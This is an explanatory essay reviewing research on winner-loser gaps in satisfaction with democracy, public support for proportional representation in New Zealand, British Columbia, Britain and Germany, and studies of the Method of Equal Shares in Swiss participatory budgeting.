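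Martini and Quaranta's index of power-sharing combines the proportionality of elections, the number of parties in parliament, the number in government, the balance between government and parliament, and how far policymakers consult interest groups. Each additional point on the index was associated with a gap in satisfaction between winners and losers that was 1.7 points smaller. The gap was smaller because losers were more satisfied, while winners were about equally satisfied at every level of power-sharing. But the index covers much more than the voting rule, so a country could score higher by consulting trade unions more often.

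Stefan Dahlberg and Jonas Linde argued in 2016 that the quality of government matters more than formal arrangements such as the electoral system. They found smaller gaps between winners and losers in European countries where democracy and public administration worked well. But Martini and Quaranta found that winners and losers benefited equally from better government. One extra point on their index of government quality, which covers corruption, the rule of law and effectiveness, was associated with about 6 points more satisfaction in both groups. Less corruption may therefore make losers more satisfied without narrowing the gap.

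*Winning, Losing, and the Quality of Democracy* (Nadeau, Daoust and Dassonneville, 2023) covers 163 elections in 51 countries between 1996 and 2018. It found that the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers was smaller in better-functioning democracies, partly because losers were more satisfied and partly because winners were less satisfied. Only the higher satisfaction among losers is evidence of greater acceptance on their part.

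### A different pattern outside Europe

Farrer and Zingher tested whether the European findings apply elsewhere. The table shows their estimates, converted to the 0–100 scale.

| Region | Countries | Gap under proportional systems | Gap under other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 12 | 4 | 7 (majoritarian) |
| Asia | 8 | About 0 | 6 (mixed) |
| Africa | 13 | 11 | 7 (majoritarian) |
| Latin America | 17 | 7 | 5 (majoritarian) |

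The European figures come from the text of Farrer and Zingher's paper. Their regression results imply larger gaps, of about 5 and 10 points, but in both sets of figures the gap is roughly half as large under proportional representation. In Africa and Latin America, the gap is larger under proportional representation.

Proportional representation may help losers only once democracy is well established. In data combined across regions, losers were more satisfied under proportional systems only in countries that had been stable democracies for about 40 years or more. In a newer democracy, voters may not know what the parties stand for or which of them would work together, so a few seats in parliament may offer little reassurance. Losers may also doubt that there will be another fair election.

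This explanation is plausible, but Farrer and Zingher did not test it directly. Most of the long-established democracies in their data are European, with exceptions such as Japan and Costa Rica, so the age of a democracy is hard to separate from other things European countries have in common.

### A widening gap

Across 92 democracies taken together, the gap between winners' and losers' satisfaction rose from 5.5 to 10.3 points between 1995 and 2024. Winners' average satisfaction stayed fairly stable while losers' fell. Dawson used 1.24 million survey responses to estimate the gap for each year, then fitted a trend line that gave more weight to the more precise estimates. Weighting countries by population made little difference to the trend.

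Individual countries reached similar gaps in different ways.

| Country | Winners | Losers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | More satisfied | Little change | Wider |
| United Kingdom | Little change | Less satisfied | Wider |
| United States | Less satisfied | Less satisfied | Slightly narrower |
| South Korea | More satisfied | More satisfied | Little change |

The American gap narrowed because satisfaction fell slightly more among winners than among losers, so the narrowing hardly shows an improvement in losers' consent. Dawson warns that the trends for single countries are uncertain. The winners and losers being compared also change over time, since many who lost one election won the next.

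Electoral reform can't explain much of the overall growth, because few countries changed their system substantially. Dawson attributes about 27% of the growth to the decline of democratic institutions such as free elections and freedom of expression. When these weaken, a government can do more harm to its opponents, so losing has worse consequences. Rising political polarization had no statistically significant effect, but the measure rated each country as a whole and could have missed changes in how individual voters feel about their opponents.

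The total increase of 4.8 points is larger than the 3-point difference between European electoral systems given in Farrer and Zingher's text, and about the same as the difference in their regression results. Losers could therefore become less satisfied even if their country adopted proportional representation, if its courts and elections deteriorated at the same time.

### Does the electoral system cause the difference?

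Countries do not adopt electoral systems at random. A country whose parties are used to compromise may be more likely to choose proportional representation, and its losers might have been relatively content under plurality too. Researchers can adjust for wealth or corruption, but a habit of compromise is much harder to measure.

Comparing the same country before and after a reform avoids some of this problem. New Zealand replaced plurality with a proportional system for its 1996 election. Van der Meer and Kern report that voters then considered the political system more responsive than they had in 1993, but their trust in government did not rise in the same way. According to Martini and Quaranta, another study found that the reform increased consent among New Zealand's losers. Farrer and Zingher cite similar evidence from Lesotho, where losers became less dissatisfied after a move toward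 proportional representation. This conflicts with their own finding that the gap between winners and losers in Africa is larger under proportional systems, which suggests that differences between African countries may have causes other than the electoral system.

Reforms often follow a period of discontent, though, so satisfaction might have recovered anyway. Reforms are also too few to give a reliable average. Within the 30 countries Martini and Quaranta studied, increases in power-sharing did not significantly narrow the gap. But most of these increases were small, and the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one they found between countries. Martini and Quaranta suggest that losers may need several elections to adjust to a new system.

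The effect of losing is easier to establish than the effect of the electoral system. After New Zealand's 2017 election, the National Party had the most seats, and most people expected it to stay in power with support from a smaller party, New Zealand First. On October 19, New Zealand First chose Labour instead. A national survey was already under way, so Tomic and colleagues could compare 1,019 people interviewed before the announcement with 789 interviewed afterward.

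Before the announcement, National and Labour voters were equally satisfied with democracy. Afterward, National voters' satisfaction was about 8 points lower on the 0–100 scale, while Labour voters' had not changed. National's votes and seats were the same as before, so its supporters were probably disappointed about losing office. Proportional representation did not prevent this drop, although we can't tell whether it made the drop smaller without a similar surprise under plurality to compare.

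*Electoral Systems and Political Attitudes* (Fischer, Lee and Lelkes, 2021) used a randomized experiment to compare affective polarization, or hostility between supporters of rival parties, under plurality and proportional representation. Earlier studies had found more of it under plurality, but Fischer and colleagues point out that these findings were only correlations. If researchers assign people to an electoral system at random, national history can't explain a difference in their attitudes. But an experiment can't recreate the decades of elections and coalitions that may be necessary before proportional representation reassures losers.

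### Satisfaction and consent

Many researchers treat a large gap in satisfaction between winners and losers as a lack of losers' consent. But Fortin-Rittberger, Harfst and Dingler (2017), in *The costs of electoral fraud*, use satisfaction to measure how well people think democracy performs, rather than its legitimacy. *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* makes the same distinction. Someone can be unhappy with how democracy is working because of unemployment or an unpopular prime minister and still believe that the government has the right to govern.

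Tomic and colleagues tested how closely satisfaction and democratic commitment are related, using surveys from 35 elections in 30 countries between 2016 and 2021. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that the will of the majority should always prevail, even over the rights of minorities, and that a strong leader is good even if the leader "bends the rules to get things done". The researchers expected winners to agree more than losers, because winners have more to gain from a powerful government.

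| Attitude | Gap on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with democracy | 8 |
| Satisfaction, after adjusting for the size of the respondent's party | 5 |
| Majority will over minority rights, with the same adjustment | 1.5 |
| Support for a leader who bends the rules, with the same adjustment | 1.5 |

Winners agreed slightly more with both statements, but these differences were much smaller than the gap in satisfaction. Hostility toward rival parties widened the satisfaction gap to more than 12 points among the most polarized voters but did not affect the other two gaps. Tomic and colleagues argue that some disappointment among losers is normal in a democracy and that researchers should not mistake it for a refusal to accept defeat.

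Adjusting for party size also matters when comparing electoral systems. Supporters of large parties tend to be more satisfied with democracy whether or not their party governs, and under plurality the winners nearly always support a large party. Some of the difference between plurality and proportional systems may therefore reflect the size of the winning parties more than how losers feel about defeat.

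However, neither statement measures losers' consent directly. Tomic and colleagues define it as accepting the result, recognizing the government's right to carry out its policies, and abiding by them. A loser who wants strong protection for minorities may do all three. Their study is good evidence that satisfaction differs from support for democratic norms, but weaker evidence that losers accept defeat. The German survey of invented election results came closer by asking whether each result was acceptable and whether people would protest. Asking the same questions in countries with different electoral systems would be a better test of whether the system affects consent.

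Identical answers can have different implications in different countries. Farrer and Zingher point out that a British person who is thoroughly dissatisfied with democracy may still be very unlikely to act against the political system, whereas a Kenyan who gives the same answer may remember the violence that followed the disputed 2007 election. A 7-point gap could reflect grumbling in one country and a real risk of conflict in another.

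## Public support for proportional representation

People can be unhappy with democracy without blaming the electoral system, so some researchers ask directly about proportional representation. About half of people in Britain would like a more proportional system. New Zealanders voted for one in 1993 and voted to keep it in 2011. Three attempts to introduce one in British Columbia, Canada, failed, although 58% of voters supported the first. Experiments suggest that people dislike large gaps between votes and seats even when their own party benefits, but they also care about who governs.

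### The same votes, different parliaments

Suppose a country has three parties and 20 districts of 100 voters each. Under single-member plurality, each district elects the candidate with the most votes.

| Districts | Red votes in each | Blue votes in each | Green votes in each | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43 | 32 | 25 | Red |
| 5 | 31 | 44 | 25 | Blue |

Proportional representation instead gives each party a share of the 20 seats that matches its share of all 2,000 votes.

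| Party | Share of votes | Seats under plurality | Seats under proportional representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40% | 15 | 8 |
| Blue | 35% | 5 | 7 |
| Green | 25% | 0 | 5 |

Under plurality, Red can govern alone even though 60% of voters chose another party. Under proportional representation, no party has a majority but any two together do, so the government depends on which parties agree to work together. Supporters of plurality see this as a weakness, because party leaders may decide after the election who governs.

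Under plurality, the number of seats a party wins also depends on where its voters live. If Green's supporters were concentrated in a few districts, the party could win several seats with the same 25%. In Britain's 2024 election, the Liberal Democrats won 12% of the vote and 11% of the seats, while Reform UK won 14% of the vote and 1% of the seats. Labour won 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote. Curtice, Scholes and colleagues (2026) write in *British Social Attitudes 43* that the result was the most disproportional in British electoral history.

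### Separating fairness from party interest

Green supporters who complain about plurality voting may think it is unfair, or they may just want more seats for their party. Researchers can't easily separate these motives in real elections, because disproportional results usually help large parties and hurt small ones.

*Voters dislike disproportionality in electoral systems*, by Plescia, Blais and Högström, summarizes an experiment that addressed this problem in Austria, Ireland, Sweden and the UK. Respondents took part in two mock elections with fictitious parties. The researchers randomly varied whether a respondent's party did well or badly and whether parties' seats were proportional to their votes. Respondents then rated their satisfaction with the voting rules from 0 to 10.

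Answers from supporters of large parties are the most informative. A disproportional result gives their party extra seats, so they should like it if they care only about their party and dislike it if they care about fairness. Supporters of small parties should prefer proportional results in either case.

Respondents were less satisfied with the rules when the result was disproportional, whether their party did well or badly. Those whose party did well were more satisfied than those whose party did badly, but the difference was not very large. Satisfaction also fell when people went from a proportional election to a disproportional one, and rose when they went the other way.

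In a four-country study by Plescia and colleagues, proportionality seemed to matter more to respondents in Britain, which lacks proportional rules, although four countries are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers had expected British respondents to mind disproportional results less because they were used to them.

People may find it easier to be fair when their party is fictitious. The Canadian experiment mentioned earlier used real parties during the 2019 election campaign. Blais and colleagues varied whether a respondent's party matched its polls or did 6 percentage points better or worse. Respondents slightly preferred proportional results, but they cared most about whether their party won the most seats and was therefore likely to form the government. People may sincerely value proportionality and still give it up to put their party in power.

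### What people would trade for proportionality

Asking people only about proportionality doesn't show what they would give up for it. In *Electoral system preferences of citizens compared*, Linhart, Jankowski and Tepe (2023) asked 3,739 people in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK to choose between pairs of hypothetical electoral systems. The systems varied randomly on six features, including proportionality, simplicity and the likelihood of a clear majority. Each respondent made five choices, from which the researchers estimated how much each feature mattered.

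Proportionality mattered most to respondents. They chose a system 58% of the time when it always guaranteed proportionality and about 40% of the time when it did not. Clear majorities came second, followed by simplicity. Respondents gave less weight to being able to vote for individual candidates and to the system's perceived legitimacy, meaning how widely society accepted it.

Left-wing respondents valued proportionality more than others did, but it was also the most important feature for people in the center and on the right. Supporters of the largest party in each country's parliament were the exception, valuing clear majorities most. This suggests some self-interest, since the largest party has the best chance of governing alone.

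These choices were easier than those real reformers face. Because the features varied independently, a system could combine full proportionality with a very good chance of a clear majority. With the votes in the example above, a proportional system could not give any single party a majority.

Other studies have looked at governments as well as seats. In *What Kind of Electoral Outcome do People Think is Good for Democracy?*, Blais, Bol and colleagues asked 15,414 people in 15 Western European countries to rate election results showing each party's votes and seats and the composition of the government. Respondents wanted governments with a parliamentary majority but few parties, and did not clearly favor either the proportional or the majoritarian ideal. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues found in 2021 that Norwegians supported greater proportionality less when told that it would help small parties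 or make governing harder.

YouGov's *Half of Britons support introducing proportional representation* reports that 46% of respondents thought it more important for seats to be allocated proportionally than for the largest party to win a majority, while 27% thought the opposite. Many respondents were also reluctant to lose their local member of parliament.

Some proportional systems keep local members. Under mixed-member proportional representation, which Germany and New Zealand use, people vote for both a local candidate and a party. The party vote determines each party's share of seats. A party's local winners fill some of its seats, and candidates from its list fill the rest. But a party can win more districts than its share of the party vote justifies. Germany used to let such a party keep the extra seats and gave other parties more seats to compensate, which made parliament larger.

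Haffert, Langenbach and Rommel (2023) describe a trilemma in which Germany can achieve only two of three goals: proportional results, a seat for every district winner and a parliament of fixed size. Each goal was popular in their survey, but no pair had majority support.

Germany fixed the size of its parliament at 630 seats. In the 2025 election, 23 candidates won their districts but did not get a seat, 18 of them from the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, the CDU/CSU. Four districts had no representative at all. In *What Drives Citizen Support for Electoral Reform?*, Gschwend, Müller and Rittmann (2025) used this outcome to test how much people care about local representation. They surveyed 3,433 Germans in March 2025. A quarter saw a map of the affected districts, another quarter saw how many winners each party had lost, and the rest saw neither.

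Neither piece of information affected average satisfaction with the reform. People in districts that had lost their winner were slightly less satisfied than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yet respondents generally agreed that district winners should always get a seat. They may like this principle without caring much when the law violates it. Alternatively, the survey may have missed a moderate effect, because fewer than 200 of the people in the comparison of those who did and did not see the map lived in affected districts.

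Party loyalty was a better predictor of satisfaction with the reform. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction averaged 3.8 among Social Democratic voters and 3.7 among Green voters, whose parties had passed the reform, and 3.3 among CDU/CSU voters, whose parties had attacked it as unfair. But learning that the CDU/CSU had lost the most district winners did not make its voters less satisfied. Gschwend and colleagues conclude that voters mostly followed their party's position instead of working out how the reform affected it.

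Their finding is compatible with the experiment by Plescia and colleagues, because the German reform kept each party's share of seats proportional. The reform affected which candidates got seats, and people may consider that a different kind of fairness.

### New Zealand's change of system

New Zealanders had good reason to think plurality voting was unfair. In 1978 and 1981, the National Party won a majority of seats with fewer votes than Labour. The Social Credit Party won 21% of the vote in 1981 but only two of the 92 seats.

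In a non-binding referendum in New Zealand in 1992, 85% voted to change the electoral system, and 71% of those who chose among four alternatives preferred mixed-member proportional representation. But in a binding referendum a year later, this system beat plurality by only 54% to 46%. Turnout was much higher in 1993, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that many people changed their minds. The 1993 choice was also between plurality and a specific replacement, whereas in 1992 voters could reject plurality without agreeing on what should follow.

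People had reasons other than fairness to vote for change. Gschwend and colleagues cite research on partisan self-interest, including a 1999 study of New Zealand by Susan Banducci and Jeffrey Karp, in which supporters of opposition parties are generally more favorable to reforms that would strengthen their party. Banducci and Karp also suggested that rejecting plurality voting could be a stronger form of protest than voting for an opposition party.

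Stillman provides evidence of protest voting. People who were angry about the economy were much more likely to vote against the existing system, whatever their background, party or social values, and this probably decided the result in favor of proportional representation. The proposal would have lost if 4% of the electorate had voted the other way, so a small number of protest votes would have been enough. Proportional representation can therefore win a referendum without most voters being convinced that it is fairer.

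In 2011, 58% of New Zealand voters chose to keep their proportional system, mixed-member proportional (MMP). According to *Evaluating Democracy in New Zealand under MMP*, fairness of representation counted only in the system's favor in that year's debate, because nobody disputed that it had given parties their fair share of seats. Under MMP, voters had also consistently elected Māori members roughly in proportion to the Māori population, with the help of seats reserved for Māori voters.

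In *New Zealand election*, the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for proportional representation in Britain, cites the higher support in 2011 as evidence that people who have experienced proportional representation want to keep it. Experience may have helped, but proportional representation was also the existing system by then, so wariness of change could have led voters to oppose it in 1993 and support it in 2011.

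Support for this system also differs from support for proportionality in general, a distinction Miller and Vowles examine in their study of New Zealand opinion. Someone might want parties to have their fair share of seats but dislike letting party leaders rank the candidates on the list.

### An informed assembly and the voters of British Columbia

Plurality voting had produced even stranger results in British Columbia. In 1996, the New Democratic Party won a majority of seats with fewer votes than the Liberals. In 2001, the Liberals won 77 of 79 seats with 58% of the vote.

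The government then created the citizens' assembly mentioned earlier, with 160 members chosen mainly by lot from people willing to take part. In 2004 they voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, a roughly proportional form of ranked-choice voting for districts with several members. Under this system, votes also transfer from candidates who have more than they need to win.

| Referendum | Votes for proportional representation | Result |
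|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1993 | 54% | Adopted |
| New Zealand, 2011 | 58% | Kept |
| British Columbia, 2005 | 58% | Not adopted |
| British Columbia, 2009 | 39% | Not adopted |
| British Columbia, 2018 | 39% | Not adopted |

The 2005 proposal failed only because it needed 60% of the vote. It won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts and a larger share of the vote than the proposal that changed New Zealand's voting system.

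The assembly's near-unanimous vote suggests that people may become more favorable to a proportional system when they learn about it. But its members had agreed to give up many weekends to study electoral reform, so they were probably more interested in it than most voters. They also discussed the options together, and some may have come to support the emerging consensus. The assembly is good evidence that ordinary people can reach a considered judgment on a technical question, but it can't establish that 95% of voters would agree if they had the same information.

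Support for the same proposal fell by 19 percentage points between the 2005 and 2009 referendums. The election held on the same day as the 2005 referendum produced a much larger opposition than the 2001 election had, so plurality may have seemed less obviously unfair by 2009. In 2018, voters first chose between plurality and proportional representation in general, then ranked three proportional systems. Plurality won easily, even though people who wanted change did not have to agree on a replacement.

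### British opinion after winning and losing

Since 1986, the British Social Attitudes survey has regularly asked people whether Britain should change the voting system for the House of Commons "to allow smaller political parties to get a fairer share of MPs" or keep it as it is "to produce effective government".

| Year | Change the system | Keep it as it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 32% | 60% |
| 1998 | 32% | 63% |
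| 2010 | 41% | 49% |
| 2011 | 27% | 66% |
| 2017 | 43% | 49% |
| 2021 | 51% | 44% |
| 2023 | 53% | 40% |
| 2024 | 60% | 36% |
| 2025 | 53% | 40% |

The wording offers one argument for each side. It does not name a replacement, so someone who wants change might still oppose a specific proposal. Support for change was lowest in 2011, the year British voters rejected ranked-choice voting for parliamentary elections by about two to one in a referendum.

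Some of the increase between 2017 and 2021 could be due to the survey's switch from face-to-face interviews to mostly online questionnaires in 2020. The switch can't explain the further rise to 60% in 2024. Support also varies with how well parties are doing.

| Party supported | Wanted change in 2023 | In 2024 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform UK | 63% | 79% | 61% |
| Conservative | 24% | 52% | 44% |
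| Liberal Democrat | 71% | 55% | 60% |
| Labour | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Green | 81% | 90% | 76% |

Conservative support for change more than doubled after the party's heaviest ever defeat, in 2024. Reform supporters became less keen once their party led the polls and might benefit from plurality voting. The figures for smaller parties are less reliable because each survey included fewer than 100 Liberal Democrats and fewer than 100 Greens.

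The people in each group also change. Reform gained many supporters between these surveys, and the newcomers may always have been more content with plurality, known in Britain as first past the post. YouGov's *31% of Reform UK voters now back retaining first past the post* helps to rule this out as the only explanation, because it covers people who had voted for Reform in 2024. Their support for proportional representation fell from at least 55% to 45%, while their support for plurality rose from 17% to 31%.

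Self-interest doesn't explain everything, however. Half of Labour supporters still wanted to change the voting system in 2025, although plurality had just given their party a huge majority. Curtice and colleagues suggest that Labour supporters had turned against the system before 2024 because, after four defeats in a row, a majority seemed hard to win. If that was their only reason, the 2024 victory should have changed more minds.

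These surveys predate Andy Burnham's pledge that Labour's manifesto would include a commitment to change the voting system. The Electoral Reform Society's *Quarter of a century of fair elections with proportional representation in Britain* (2026) calls the pledge historic. If British voters follow their parties, as German voters seem to, it could make Labour supporters keener on reform and Labour's opponents more hostile to it, even if neither group changes its mind about what is fair.

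## How familiarity and explanation change preferences over rules

When British voters rejected ranked-choice voting in 2011, most had elected members of parliament only by plurality. Reformers often hope that people will like a new rule more once they know it better. This can happen for at least four reasons: people may favor whatever rule is already in place, come to like a rule by using it, understand it better after an explanation, or learn who gains from it.

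These reasons are easy to confuse, but they have different implications. If people favor whatever rule is already in place, almost any reform will become more popular after it passes. But support may disappear at the next vote if people like a rule because their side has just won under it.

### The advantage of already existing

Longevity bias is psychologists' term for favoring things because they have existed longer. In a 2010 paper, Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall reported that participants preferred a university's existing requirement to an alternative, and that the preference was stronger when they were told the requirement was older. Participants also rated acupuncture more favorably when they read that people had practiced it for longer.

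In a 2010 paper, Avital Moshinsky and Maya Bar-Hillel varied which of two policies they described as the current one. Participants found the same policy more attractive when it had that label.

Liking something more after repeated contact with it is a separate effect from liking it more because it seems older. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people liked nonsense words and unfamiliar characters more after seeing them more often. Eidelman and colleagues' participants had no extra contact with the practices they thought were older, so exposure can't explain their answers.

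These experiments didn't test voting rules, but the same biases could increase support for plurality in countries that have used it for generations. They could also protect a reform once it is in place, as may have happened in New Zealand. Favoring an existing rule can be reasonable, since people have seen how it works and changing it has drawbacks.

People may also judge familiar and unfamiliar procedures differently. In *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, Hänggli Fricker, Wellings and colleagues (2024) used four Swiss studies to compare opinions of routine decisions with opinions of a new way to spend a city's money. People judged participation, the fairness of the process and the result together for routine decisions but separately for the new procedure, which suggests that they were thinking about the new procedure more actively. Perceived fairness was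 important in both cases.

### Why ranked-choice voting lost in Britain

The UK's 2011 referendum ballot described "first past the post" as the system used at present and asked whether to replace it with the "alternative vote", the British name for ranked-choice voting. This wording labeled one rule as the existing one, much as Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel did. Only 32% voted for the change, on a turnout of 42%.

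Support for reform fell between 2010 and 2011 even though the campaign gave people more information about ranked-choice voting, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the decline. A general preference for the existing rule doesn't fully explain it either, because that preference would have been present in both years.

Voters also learned who supported and opposed the reform. The Conservatives opposed it and Labour was divided. Its best-known supporter was Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, who had become unpopular after taking his party into government with the Conservatives. Opponents argued that the change would be expensive. Paul Whiteley and colleagues analyzed surveys from the campaign and linked people's votes to their party loyalties, their opinions of the party leaders, and what they thought the change would cost and achieve.

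Even many reformers were unenthusiastic, because ranked-choice voting in single-member districts is not proportional. Clegg himself had called it "a miserable little compromise" before the 2010 election. Because the proposal also had unpopular advocates and lukewarm supporters, the referendum is a poor test of how much unfamiliarity alone reduces support for a voting rule.

### Giving every voter a share of the budget

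Researchers can control more of these influences when people choose between two ways of counting votes in participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on local projects for a city to fund. Most cities fund projects in order of votes received, skipping any that cost more than the remaining budget. A few have switched to the Method of Equal Shares.

Suppose ten voters have 10,000 francs to spend on four projects, and each voter approves the projects they like.

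| Project | Cost (francs) | Supporters | Usual method | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 8,000 | Voters 1–6 | Wins | Loses |
| Garden | 4,000 | Voters 1–5 | Loses | Wins |
| Bicycle repair station | 4,000 | Voters 7–10 | Loses | Wins |
| Concert | 2,000 | Voters 4–6 | Wins | Wins |

Under the usual method, the playground wins with six votes and leaves 2,000 francs. That is too little for the garden or the repair station but exactly enough for the concert, and voters 7 to 10 get nothing.

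The Method of Equal Shares starts by giving each voter an imaginary 1,000 francs. A project can win only if its supporters have enough left between them to pay for it. They split the cost equally, except that anyone who can't afford an equal part pays whatever they have left and the others make up the difference. The next winner is always the affordable project whose highest-paying supporter would cover the smallest fraction of its cost, which is usually the project with the most supporters.

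1. The playground's six supporters have only 6,000 francs, so they can't afford it.
2. The garden's five supporters pay 800 francs each and have 200 left.
3. The repair station's four supporters pay 1,000 francs each and have nothing left.
4. The concert's three supporters have 200, 200 and 1,000 francs left. They are 600 short.

This leaves 2,000 francs of the real budget unspent. The usual remedy is to repeat the calculation with gradually larger shares until the winning projects would cost more than the budget. With shares of 1,200 francs, the playground's supporters have 7,200 francs, still too little. The garden and the repair station win as before, and the concert's supporters now have 400, 400 and 1,200 francs left, which together exactly cover its cost. The three winners use up the real budget of 10,000 francs.

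Every voter now gets at least one project they supported, but the playground loses despite having the most votes. This is typical of Equal Shares. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) applied both methods to the ballots from 811 past votes. Equal Shares was less likely to fund the four most popular projects and more likely to fund less popular ones. In 345 votes with data on project type, culture, education and welfare tended to gain from Equal Shares, while public spaces, parks and transport tended to lose.

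People who learn how a voting rule works may also learn whether it helps the projects they like. This makes it hard to tell whether an explanation changes their opinion by improving their understanding or by showing them who gains.

### Three explanations for Zurich students

Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, tested how explanations affect opinions of the two methods. In March 2023 they recruited 180 students from Zurich's two main universities. Only 16 of the students had heard of participatory budgeting. The students voted on 24 invented or adapted local projects using six kinds of ballot.

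The students then saw two sets of winning projects, labeled A and B. The usual method had produced A and Equal Shares had produced B. Both results were based on the votes of 200 simulated people, not the students' own. The students rated the fairness of each result, read one of three explanations, and then rated the fairness of the two methods.

One group read a roughly 100-word explanation of how each method works, with a diagram. The second saw how much of the spending went to projects that each simulated voter had supported. The third saw how each method divided the money among districts and types of project, alongside the corresponding shares of voters. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −2 (extremely unfair) to 2 (extremely fair).

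| Explanation | Equal Shares before | Equal Shares after | Usual method before | Usual method after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the methods work | 0.54 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| What individual voters got | 0.63 | 0.80 | Below 0 | Slightly above 0 |
| What districts and project types got | 0.64 | 0.97 | Near 0 | −0.31 |

Students therefore considered Equal Shares fairer before they knew how it worked. The results table listed each project's district and type, so many may have noticed that Equal Shares spread the money more evenly across the city. Reading how the methods work roughly doubled the gap between them, from 0.43 to 0.87 points.

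Better understanding is a plausible reason, but the students who read how the methods work rated Equal Shares as fairer than the usual method despite reporting that they understood it less well. In this group, 49% said they understood Equal Shares "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 87% for the usual method. They also read that Equal Shares divides the budget equally among voters, and someone could find that idea appealing without being able to follow the calculation.

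The effects of the other explanations depended on which facts people saw. The charts of districts and project types emphasized what Equal Shares does well, and the usual method's rating fell. The charts of individual voters showed that more people got at least one project they wanted under Equal Shares, but that the usual method spent a larger share of the budget on projects the average voter had approved. Among people who saw these charts, both methods' ratings rose, but the rating of Equal Shares rose less than in the other two groups.

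Every student read an explanation, so no comparison group answered the question twice without reading one. Repetition alone probably can't explain the increase for Equal Shares, since the usual method's rating hardly changed in the group that read how the methods work. Yang and colleagues also report large increases in trust, but these are less reliable because the labels on the trust scale changed between the two questions.

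The researchers weren't neutral, since one of them, Dominik Peters, helped devise the Method of Equal Shares. They hid the methods' names, which removed one source of influence, but they also wrote the explanations. An opponent of Equal Shares might have told students that it can reject the most popular project.

Students who had supported more of the winning projects tended to rate the usual method's result as fairer. There was no significant relationship of this kind for Equal Shares, so its higher ratings don't seem to depend on personal success. However, both results were simulated, so the students had nothing to win or lose.

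Students in the experiment tried the six kinds of ballot in the same order but did not rate the later ones as easier, so a few minutes of practice made no obvious difference. They most often recommended that cities use ballots on which voters choose five projects and then either rank them or divide ten points among them. They least often recommended the ballot they found easiest, which let them select any number of projects. Ease had almost no relationship with their recommendations once Yang and colleagues accounted for how well students thought each ballot captured their preferences.

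### Aarau before and after the vote

Later in 2023, the Swiss city of Aarau used the Method of Equal Shares to distribute 50,000 francs of public money. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), who helped the city design the vote, describe it in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*. Residents proposed 161 ideas, of which 33 reached the ballot. In June, 1,703 people voted by dividing ten points among at least three projects. With this kind of ballot, the method assigns more of a project's cost to the voters who gave it more points.

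Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the usual method would have funded seven. Five districts got more projects than they would have under the usual method, and none got fewer. The most prominent loser was a "wild bees' paradise", which would have cost 20,000 francs, or 40% of the budget. It was the third most popular project; 34% of voters supported it.

The researchers surveyed people between January and March, before the vote, and again between July and September. They linked the answers to each person's vote through an anonymous code.

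| Opinion of Equal Shares | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred it to the usual method | 54% | 80% |
| Considered it fairer than the usual method | 45% | 89% |

These changes are far larger than those in most studies of voting rules, and they come from people who had voted in a binding election. But they rest on a small part of the original sample. Of the 3,592 people who answered the first survey, only those who gave an email address could take the second, and 808 did so. It appears that only 252 people completed both surveys and voted, or 7% of the original respondents and 15% of the voters.

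Pournaras and colleagues compared the same people's answers over time, so dropout can't have created the change among those who stayed. It could still make the change unrepresentative, because people who enjoyed the vote were probably more willing to answer a second survey about it than people who thought it was a waste of time. Pournaras and colleagues do not report how the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

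The questions also changed. In the first survey, people ranked three methods for a hypothetical vote with five voters and five projects. The methods were labelled "most votes", "most of the budget" and "satisfy most voters", the last of which seems to have been Equal Shares. In the second survey, people chose among three results for Aarau's actual vote, two of which came from versions of Equal Shares that differed only in how they spent leftover money. If the 80% and 89% combine both versions, people choosing at random would have picked Equal Shares two-thirds of the time in the second survey, compared with one-third in the first. Some of the increase could therefore come from the options offered.

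People in the second survey first compared the results without an explanation and then with one. Pournaras and colleagues found that the explanation added only about 5% to the shift in preferences, and they conclude that the results alone are enough to change people's minds. That conclusion is too strong because the city had explained Equal Shares on its website and at meetings before the vote, and it published charts comparing the two methods afterward. Respondents who had seen this material had not formed their opinions from the results alone. The finding suggests that one more explanation makes little difference after a long information campaign.

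Some of that information was also persuasive. Pournaras and colleagues say they wanted to present the winning projects as an example of fairness between districts. Their charts showed how Equal Shares gave small community projects a chance of winning. In the Zurich experiment, similar charts had lowered the fairness rating of the usual method.

Respondents were less positive when asked about the details. After the vote, 53% said they understood how Equal Shares had calculated the winners, and 56% said they understood why some projects with more votes had lost, but only 41% thought it was fair that those projects lost. If these figures cover the same people as the 89% who considered Equal Shares fairer, nearly half of respondents considered it fairer without agreeing that a project with more votes should lose. They may have liked the list of winners more than the principle behind it.

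### Were the losers convinced?

Among people who had supported the bee project, more preferred Equal Shares than the usual method, even though the usual method would have funded the project. This is the best evidence against a purely selfish explanation. Support for Equal Shares also grew among people who did not accept the result of the vote.

However, most of these people probably got something else they wanted, since everyone had to support at least three projects and more than half of the projects won. Self-interest also played some part. Of the personal characteristics the researchers tested, support for the bee project best predicted whether someone would change their preferred method after seeing the results. Its supporters were overrepresented among people who switched to the usual method, as were those who had got few of the projects they wanted.

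Pournaras and colleagues call this analysis causal and describe the people who switched to Equal Shares as having stronger democratic values, such as altruism. Their models can show which characteristics are associated with a change of opinion, but not that altruism caused the change. It is also not obvious that someone who prefers to fund the most popular project is less democratic.

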